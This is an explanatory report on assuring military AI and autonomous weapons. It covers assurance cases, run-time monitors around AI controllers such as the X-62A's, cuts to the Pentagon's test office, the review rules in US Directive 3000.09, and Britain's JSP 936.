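In an assurance case, engineers have to write the argument down. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a version for the Pentagon. Every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. A team supports this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence. One small part of the case for the mine-hunting vehicle might look like this:

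| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over sand, in water less than 30 metres deep, the vehicle finds at least 90 percent of mines. |
| Argument | The trials used the same software as the navy will, and resembled its real searches in every way that affects detection. |
| Evidence | The vehicle found 97 of 100 dummy mines off a sandy coast. |
| Doubt | Every dummy had a smooth casing, and the vehicle may not recognise rough ones. |

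The evidence looks strong enough. If the detections were independent, 97 out of 100 supports a detection rate of at least 92 percent with 95 percent confidence. The argument is weaker because the trials differed from real searches in a way that could matter. The team could test mines with rough casings or limit its claim to smooth ones. The narrower claim might be accurate but of little use to a commander who doesn't know which kind of mine the enemy laid.

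Dstl thinks teams should deliberately look for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave. It suggests that a team that has found none probably hasn't looked hard enough. Dstl also distinguishes evidence about the product, such as trial results, from evidence about the process that produced it, such as the supplier's record and engineering methods. A case normally needs both, but good methods can't make up for a vehicle that misses mines.

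Assumptions are easy to overlook. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a robot. The camera works only if body heat shows through the workers' clothes, so the safety case may have to restrict what they wear. The claim about the vehicle might also depend on the water being clear enough for the vehicle to keep its position, which someone has to check on the day.

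Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The last phase matters because a software update or a new type of mine can invalidate part of the argument. They acknowledge that no system is free of risk, so the people concerned have to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. They also hope that one framework will expose problems that specialists might miss when each covers only their own area. For instance, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously.

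Assurance cases have two problems. One is that confidence in the top-level claim falls as it depends on more claims. If it depends on ten narrower ones, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The other is that the people who write the case usually want the system to pass. The British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An assurance case is therefore most useful when someone independent looks for flaws in it.

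### Run-time assurance

If testing can't show that a complex controller will always behave, engineers can surround it with something simpler that they are able to verify. This is run-time assurance, one of the methods that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends. It works like this on the mine-hunting vehicle:

1. The complex controller, which may include learned software, chooses where to go.
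2. A simple monitor repeatedly measures a few quantities, such as the distance to the edge of the permitted area.
3. A switching rule compares these with fixed limits.
4. If the vehicle is about to cross a limit, a verified backup takes over. It might stop the vehicle and bring it to the surface.

The rule has to act while the backup still has room to work. Suppose the vehicle approaches the edge at speed *v*, the backup takes *t* seconds to respond and then slows the vehicle at a rate *a*, and the vehicle's estimate of its position may be wrong by *e* metres. The monitor should switch when the measured distance *d* falls to

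d = vt + v²/(2a) + e.

At 2 metres a second, with a response time of 1 second, a deceleration of 0.25 metres per second squared and a position error of up to 5 metres, the margin is 2 metres for the response, 8 for braking and 5 for position error, or 15 metres in total. Engineers can check that sum thoroughly without understanding how the complex controller works. If they make the margin too large, the backup will keep interrupting safe searches. The automatic system that keeps F-16s from hitting the ground works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

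#### The X-62A

The US Air Force used a form of run-time assurance to let AI fly a real fighter, the X-62A. Engineers modified this two-seat F-16, which carried Frank Kendall in 2024, so that experimental software could control it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. By September 2023, it had flown mock dogfights against a piloted F-16.

The AI was the complex controller. Automatic "safety trips" monitored the aircraft and disconnected the experimental software if the aircraft exceeded set limits, such as those on the forces acting on it. Control then returned to the F-16's ordinary flight system and a safety pilot, who could also disconnect the AI by hand. The backup was therefore partly human, unlike the one on the mine-hunting vehicle.

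This arrangement made it practical to test software that was changing quickly. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, too many for engineers to prove the AI safe from scratch each time. It also said the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a small number of flights by expert crews and doesn't cover automatic interventions.

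#### What a monitor can't judge

Run-time assurance enforces only the limits that engineers have specified. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum height or a munition inside a permitted area, because height and position are easy to measure and the limits are clear. It could also block an attack on anything an operator had not selected. But it cannot check whether the target is the right one. To distinguish a rocket launcher from an ambulance, a monitor would need its own image recogniser, which would be about as hard to verify as the one it was checking.

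A second recogniser might still help if it used a different sensor and made different mistakes, but it would no longer be a simple, verified monitor. Even simple limits depend on sensors, so a mine-hunting vehicle whose position estimate is wrong by 50 metres will stay inside the wrong area. The backup action can also be dangerous, for example if the vehicle surfaces beneath a landing craft.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

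All of these methods depend on people willing to report that a system has failed. Congress created the Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E) in 1983 for this purpose. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by more than half.

The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth argued that these made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He also said the cut would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), unnamed sources said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence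 project, had at least partly triggered the decision.

Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, might deliver weapons sooner but risked losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the office would also lose the contractors who filled gaps in its expertise and, in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, questioned whether the office could still do what the law requires.

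GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes figures for the office's authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
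| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has therefore regained some posts, mainly in space and cyber, but land warfare has barely recovered. The office's size before the order is uncertain. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for a figure of 126 civilian posts. News reports at the time of the order gave 94 staff, including military personnel. All the accounts agree that the order left 30 civilians.

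The independent test office's oversight list also shrank through removals, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. This matters for autonomous systems because the office approves exceptions to the DoD manual only for systems on the list. The manual still applies to other programmes, but the office has less say over whether they follow it.

According to GAO findings quoted in the lawmakers' letter, some of the remaining staff then had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they had trouble overseeing programmes because they lacked access to a central, contractor-managed store of test data. GAO also reported concern that the armed services might be using fast-track development routes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route.

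The cuts' effects on weapons are harder to show than these effects on the office. The summary of Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reads as though troops had already received weapons with undocumented faults because of the cuts. GAO, as quoted by the lawmakers, says more cautiously that the cuts "increase the risk" of this. No public evidence links the cuts to the failure of a particular autonomous system, but this is weak reassurance because the concern is that nobody would have recorded the fault.

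Outsiders now have less chance of learning about test results. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the change at the end of August, along with the Pentagon's position that cutting the office saves money. POGO has put copies of the old reports online. The public learned of the US Navy drone boat's poor reliability from documents like these.

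### The standard methods ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had until October 3 to submit the standard testing methods that the White House memorandum required. The Pentagon was to work through the director of the NSA. Two White House officials would review the methods before publication.

The government does not appear to have published any by early December. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate". The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

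Testers most need the new methods for generative AI and reinforcement learning, which the existing manual excludes. The June memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available "without delay", and some of the AI agents developed for DARPA's dogfights use reinforcement learning.

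## What approvals does a US autonomous weapon need?

In the United States, an autonomous weapon may have to pass three checks before troops can use it. Testers establish what it can do, but they can't block its purchase, even if their report shows that it often attacks the wrong vehicles. Lawyers examine whether anyone could use it lawfully. Some weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding.

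This senior review comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive sets conditions that a weapon has to meet. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### Which weapons need senior review?

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use puts it in one of the classes that the Department of Defense exempts:

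- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode does not qualify.
- **Supervised defence of people.** These weapons protect a crewed vehicle, a ship or an occupied base against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. An operator must be able to stop them, and they may target only equipment, such as incoming missiles.
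- **Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles.** The same limits apply, except that the attack doesn't have to be fast or numerous.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons** used against equipment, such as a device that jams a drone's electronics.

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But it also seems to cover Patriot in automatic mode, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption removes only the need for senior officials' approval, so exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

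The military service that wants the weapon normally works out whether the weapon is exempt. The service can ask a Pentagon working group for advice, and department guidance is supposed to require the service to document its conclusion before development and again before fielding. However, the directive doesn't require anyone outside the service to confirm that conclusion.

### What do the reviewers have to verify?

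Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

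| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design will let commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
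| Unintended engagements | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets" | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy actions | The tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct it |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

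Reviewers must also check at both stages that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles.

A company can build early prototypes before any senior official has approved the idea, because the first review is required only before formal development. In a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin full engineering work. In other programmes, it starts after a preliminary design review. A prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded, so it must pass the second review even if the service calls it experimental.

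The hardest judgment is how much testing is enough. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve only by never attacking.

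This is sensible, but the directive doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. One group of reviewers could reject a weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 100 launches, and another could approve it, without either breaking the rules. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it doesn't set any.

The directive requires testers to check that AI in weapons is robust, but it leaves the methods to other documents, such as the Pentagon's testing manual. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only half right when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

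### Two weapons in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Two invented weapons can serve as examples. One is a gun on a supply ship that automatically shoots at incoming missiles and drones while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The other is the munition from the ambulance case, which searches an area for mobile rocket launchers and gives an operator 15 seconds to cancel each attack.

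| Question | Ship's gun | Munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it meant only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends people on a platform or base from fast or massed attacks by targeting equipment? | Yes | No, it goes looking for targets |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles by targeting equipment? | Not needed | No |
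| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not needed | No, it carries explosives |
| Result | Exempt | Senior review before development and before fielding |

Both weapons have an operator who can intervene, so supervision alone doesn't exempt a weapon from senior review. The gun is exempt because it also defends a crewed ship and fires only at equipment. Using it against swimmers would require senior review because it would then be targeting people. Field commanders may not make that change without specific approval.

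The munition's makers could avoid senior review by removing its autonomous mode and having an operator select every launcher it attacks. This might make the weapon safer. But if the operator merely confirms whatever the software suggests, the weapon could avoid review even though the software still largely chooses the targets. Services and companies in a hurry therefore have a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous.

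### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. Such a requirement would make no sense alongside the directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without that approval. Many people believe that US policy requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, but the phrase doesn't appear in the directive.

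A US autonomous weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. For example, a commander might send a munition to search one valley for half an hour. Within those limits, it may attack a launcher without asking anyone. If it can't complete an attack within them, it has to stop or ask an operator.

This depends heavily on what the commander knows about the munition's errors, so the directive requires training on a weapon's limitations as well as its capabilities.

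Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive leaves much to officials' discretion.

### When does a modified weapon need a new review?

An approved weapon has to go through both stages again if changes make it "substantially differ" from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially".

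If reviewers approved the munition for open desert, using it in a city would clearly need a new review, but it is harder to tell whether a software update needs one. In the ambulance case, version 4.1 made the munition ten times as likely to mistake a box-shaped vehicle for a launcher, yet the official who approved the update considered it minor and could easily have decided that it needed no senior review. A better rule would be based on how much the weapon's behaviour had changed, for example by requiring a new review if any important error rate doubled.

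The testing rules provide some protection, because any change made after a weapon's first operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. But DOT&E, which directs this testing, has lost about half its civilian posts.

The directive also requires a service to show, before fielding a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. This is a good safety requirement, but each quick correction produces a version that the senior reviewers have never seen.

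#### Who can waive the review?

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require an announcement. However, the waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon would still need testing and a legal review.

The board created by the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy may have a broader waiver power, because it can waive any requirement not set by statute and the directive is a policy. LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026.

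### What can a legal review examine?

The legal review is separate from the senior review and covers far more weapons, including ordinary rifles and bombs. Many countries conduct such reviews because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the United States never ratified that treaty but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

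The lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users could direct it at military targets. They do not approve particular attacks. A rifle can pass even though a soldier could use it to murder a prisoner, because it also has lawful uses.

With a rifle, lawyers can answer these questions from the design and a few tests. The munition is harder to assess because its ability to distinguish a launcher from an ambulance depends on what its software has learned. The lawyers have to rely on test results, which apply only to the version tested and to conditions like those in the tests. They might conclude that the munition is lawful in open desert but that nobody has shown it could be lawful in a town, a restriction that is useful if the commander is told about it.

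The directive requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous weapon, and this rule isn't explicitly limited to substantial modifications. As written, it covers more updates than the rule for senior review. But it is unclear whether retraining the same software on new images counts as a modification. If it does, lawyers could have to do a great many reviews.

Wood and Hamilton explain that this is difficult because armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

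Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance. They might allow engineers to retrain the munition without a new review if it still mistook no more than 2 in 1,000 box-shaped vehicles for launchers in a fixed set of tests. Version 4.1, which mistook 20, would have gone back to the lawyers. This approach works only for errors that someone thought to measure. It also works poorly for a weapon that keeps learning during missions, because nobody can test a version that doesn't exist yet. For such a weapon, the lawyers could examine the limits on what it may learn, or require it to stop learning before launch.

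Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development rather than at the end. An adviser who noticed in the first month that the training images included no ambulances could save the company from rebuilding several later versions. Evidence from these reviews would also help testers and senior reviewers, who draw on much of the same material.

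The weakness is that companies would decide whether to ask for the advice and whether to follow it. Advisers who work beside engineers for years may also become reluctant to see the project fail. The idea seems useful as preparation for an independent review, but it would be a bad replacement for one. Wood and Hamilton themselves oppose cutting back reviews to save time.

### How many weapons have officials reviewed?

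The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of the autonomous weapons that senior officials have reviewed, approved or rejected. In 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

Members of Congress should know more than the public, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of approved weapons and their limits would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could publish totals without revealing much.

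Even totals for reviews and rejections would be ambiguous. A total of zero rejections could mean that officials approve everything, or that the services drop bad proposals before submitting them. A low number of reviews could mean that the United States has few autonomous weapons, or that the services classify most of them as exempt. It would therefore help to know how many weapons the services had declared exempt, and under which exemption.

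### What happened to the 2026 revision?

On June 5, 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS, the annual reviews are meant to keep up with rapid changes in what the technology can do. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the reviews should ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

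The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. On September 23, nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as current policy and referred readers to the 2023 text. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it. If so, a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

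Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24, with additions including the AI principles, the flow chart and the working group, but placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which wanted stronger rules, also found that the revision did not radically change the policy.

The next version of the directive will probably have to address the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and planned to talk to Congress by the end of December about giving it authority to buy equipment. The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, but it makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command buys its own drones, the directive should make clear who has to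 submit them.

### What should a new version change?

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include targeting software. The directive's current definition doesn't cover programs that suggest targets to an operator, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A targeting program can therefore influence thousands of attacks without any senior review, while a new type of munition needs two such reviews.

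The strike on the school in Minab is a good reason to take this seriously, because officials reportedly found that excessive reliance on a targeting program contributed to it. But the senior review suits munitions better than software that changes every week. Reviewers would have to decide which updates were substantial, and they could easily approve most of them unread. A broad definition might also cover programs that only sort photographs.

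A House draft of the annual defence bill takes a narrower approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. This would cover targeting software without calling it a weapon. It seems the better choice if the guidelines include tests a program can fail.

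Just Security recommends updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. In its example of a drone swarm hunting scattered tanks, the need for senior review depends on whether the tanks still count as the "specific target group" that the commander selected. If they do, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt. A clearer definition could settle this quickly, perhaps by limiting how old the commander's information may be or how far the targets may have moved. But it wouldn't address software that only recommends targets.

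**Several senators** want to put limits into law. A law would be harder to waive than a directive, and a new defense secretary couldn't cancel it. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its June 2026 draft of the defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to have:

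- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also create a store of data on failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

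The framework urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. But its first three requirements could be stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch. It isn't clear how a munition flying through heavy jamming could allow manual control. Congress would have to specify whether a weapon needs these functions all the time or only while its radio link works. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, by contrast, has a rule for weapons that lose contact.

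The store of failure data may be the most useful part. Reviewers could use it to learn whether the weapons they approved performed as expected, and a pattern of near misses might reveal a fault before it killed anyone. However, the draft relies heavily on DOT&E to ensure that weapons work against enemies who adapt, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

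The committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Some proposals would change the definitions, but another bill in Congress, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as the directive does.

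On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from the House and Senate versions of the defence bill. It replaces the June draft, so the framework is evidence of what the committee wanted, but not necessarily of what the law will require. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include sections on the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, which the Pentagon removed from its website this year, and on how much autonomy unmanned ships need.

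## How do Britain and Australia apply their principles to projects?

Britain applies the same approval procedure to software that only recommends targets as it does to a weapon, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires no senior review for such software. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers most AI that the ministry builds or buys for a defence purpose, including image recognition, planning tools and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text, and office assistants used for low-risk documents. British staff must follow JSP 936, while Australia has published practical tools that appear to be optional for its project teams.

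### Rating the risk

A British team must assess a project's ethical risks at the start, and again if a change in scope or outputs could alter them. *Supporting Resources*, a page of the training tool made with Dstl, says that the toolkit for this is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not public. According to another page, *The UK's AI Principles*, the team begins by answering five "primer questions", then identifies everyone with a stake in the system. The fifth question asks how the system might fail, whom that would affect, how people might misuse it, and what would happen if nobody used it.

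The mine-hunting vehicle's worst failure is to report a mined lane as clear, which could kill the landing party and perhaps fishing crews after the war. A navy might misuse the vehicle by sending it into water it was not designed for. But if nobody used it, divers would have to search the minefield. The question about disuse is valuable because it makes a team consider the risks of the old method.

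The team combines the impact and likelihood of the risks into one rating, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
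| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Navy, which can delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore reach ministers if it is dangerous enough. A British team would avoid senior review if the risk were estimated to be low. Making the weapon semi-autonomous wouldn't be enough, though it can be for an American team. The ministry says AI used in attacks merits "special attention", but even these projects go to its AI policy unit only if their risk rating is high enough.

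A team can also easily underestimate the rating because it is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the vehicle misses 20 of every 100 mines, and a second vehicle checks each lane and finds 90 percent of the mines the first missed. Only 2 mines in 100 remain, and the team might rate the risk as moderate. But if both vehicles use the same recognition software, the second may miss the same 20 mines. The project would then have avoided defence-wide scrutiny because of a safeguard that didn't work. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects, and checking such assumptions would be a good use of it.

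### What evidence does a team need?

The team must define the system's operational design domain and test the system throughout it, including at its edges. It must also show that the system behaves safely when it encounters something outside the domain. If the product was designed for civilian use, the team must identify how military use differs, a difference the UK Ministry of Defence calls the "military delta". For example, a vehicle built to inspect pipelines may never have had to find a deliberately hidden object.

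Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the ministry suggests that it may be enough for the new system to be "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. A system can meet this standard and still be dangerously worse in some conditions. Suppose divers find 95 percent of mines everywhere, while the vehicle finds 99 percent in sand and 80 percent in mud. If 90 percent of the mines are in sand, the vehicle finds about 97 percent overall and meets the standard, but the commander of a landing in a muddy estuary would still be better off with the divers.

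Engineers can usually trace a requirement to the code that implements it, but they often can't do this with machine-learned software. The ministry therefore wants riskier projects to record why they need AI. Teams must also show that the training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. If the remaining doubt is too great for the application, they must not adopt the AI.

**AI from suppliers** must meet the same standard of confidence as AI made inside the ministry. Suppliers must show that they are competent to build it and explain why any third-party software they used doesn't undermine confidence in the result. Someone must also document where all the training and test data came from and confirm that its use is legal and ethical.

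The rule on data may soon be difficult to apply. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and can now train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. British officials would need to know how each image was collected, and should check that its labels are accurate. If a drone filmed a burning vehicle at night and a tired analyst labelled it a tank, it may be impossible to check the label now. Yet the data is valuable because it comes from real combat, which a test range can't reproduce.

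#### Model cards and system cards

The ministry's Defence AI Centre later published a handbook to help teams and suppliers produce this evidence. The handbook's templates include a short "model card" that records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, according to *AI and Defence*, a summary by the lawyer Whittaker. A "system card" covers the deployed system and its surroundings. The recogniser's model card might report that it found 95 percent of the mines in a set of sonar images. The system card would also need to record that drift in the vehicle's navigation can leave part of the seabed unsearched.

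The handbook sets out activities, evidence and escalation routes for each stage of a project, from its start through testing and deployment to monitoring. It treats assurance as a cycle, so teams keep updating the cards. When Whittaker wrote, the handbook's legal and ethical section was still in development.

In the invented ambulance case, a card showing the tenfold increase in errors would have made the update much harder to approve as minor. But a developer who describes such an increase as slight may also fill in a card badly, so someone else has to compare the card with the test results.

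### Monitoring and handover

Once a system is in use, the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to keep checking that its surroundings remain within the operational design domain and that it still performs acceptably. After retraining, tests must cover old abilities as well as new ones. *Principles into Practice*, another page of the Dstl-backed tool, adds that teams should report incidents and malfunctions and act on what they learn.

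JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", which could mean every hour or every six months. A team in a hurry might keep checking the depth and seabed, which the vehicle measures anyway, but neglect the detection rate, which is much harder to check. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and still fail six months into operational use. It also notes that the ministry has not yet turned the monitoring rule into concrete contract terms.

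Responsibility can also get lost when a system passes from its developers to its users. The organisation handing it over must ensure that the recipient has proper arrangements for accountability, and one of the recipient's senior officers must understand and accept the risk.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year. The 17 included the Army, the nuclear weapons establishment and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker that the ministry owns.

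RAISOs make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate problems. They do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. Each organisation must also send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors could check.

The first statements described a system that was still being developed. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. All the statements identified a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. It also admitted that it was still turning its policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

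The Ministry of Defence nevertheless concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". This is hard to reconcile with the shortage of people qualified to do that work. The conclusion also relies on what organisations reported about themselves. The report doesn't include the names of any projects, the number that teams had assessed, or the ratings those projects received. Its summary includes a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them.

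A more recent disclosure raises doubts about how much the ministry knows about its own use of AI. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported on a freedom of information response showing that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This doesn't necessarily break the rules. JSP 936 requires a document to state that AI helped produce it, but exempts common office tools when the resulting document is low-risk. However, without central records the ministry would struggle to find out how often staff misjudge which documents are low-risk.

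### Where the directive is hard to apply

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined these problems in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 review of JSP 936. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises their work. They went through the requirements systematically and grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 is a sound foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations.

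Cockburn and Farrow analysed the text but did not follow projects through the process. Their review can therefore show where teams are likely to have trouble, but not how often they do. The RAISOs, who work inside the ministry, also complained of too little expertise and practical guidance, which gives the review some support.

Teams could disagree about what evidence is adequate because JSP 936 requires confidence "commensurate with the risk" without attaching a number to any rating. For a system with a major risk, one competent team might demand 99 percent reliability and another might accept 90 percent, which needs about a tenth as many trials. Both could argue that they had complied. The ministry could partly fix this by setting a minimum level of confidence for each rating, although teams would still have to decide which failures to count.

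These gaps matter more as the ministry adopts AI faster. Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is meant to create a "fundamentally new approach" to getting AI to the front line, according to the UK government's *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK defence*. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry uses AI. JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory for the ministry's staff, so greater transparency would probably make more difference than a testing mandate. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a team did the tests or how the system performed.

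### The Australian tools

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, the 2021 technical report led by Devitt, grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with more than 100 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry. It offers three tools, which become more demanding as the risk grows.

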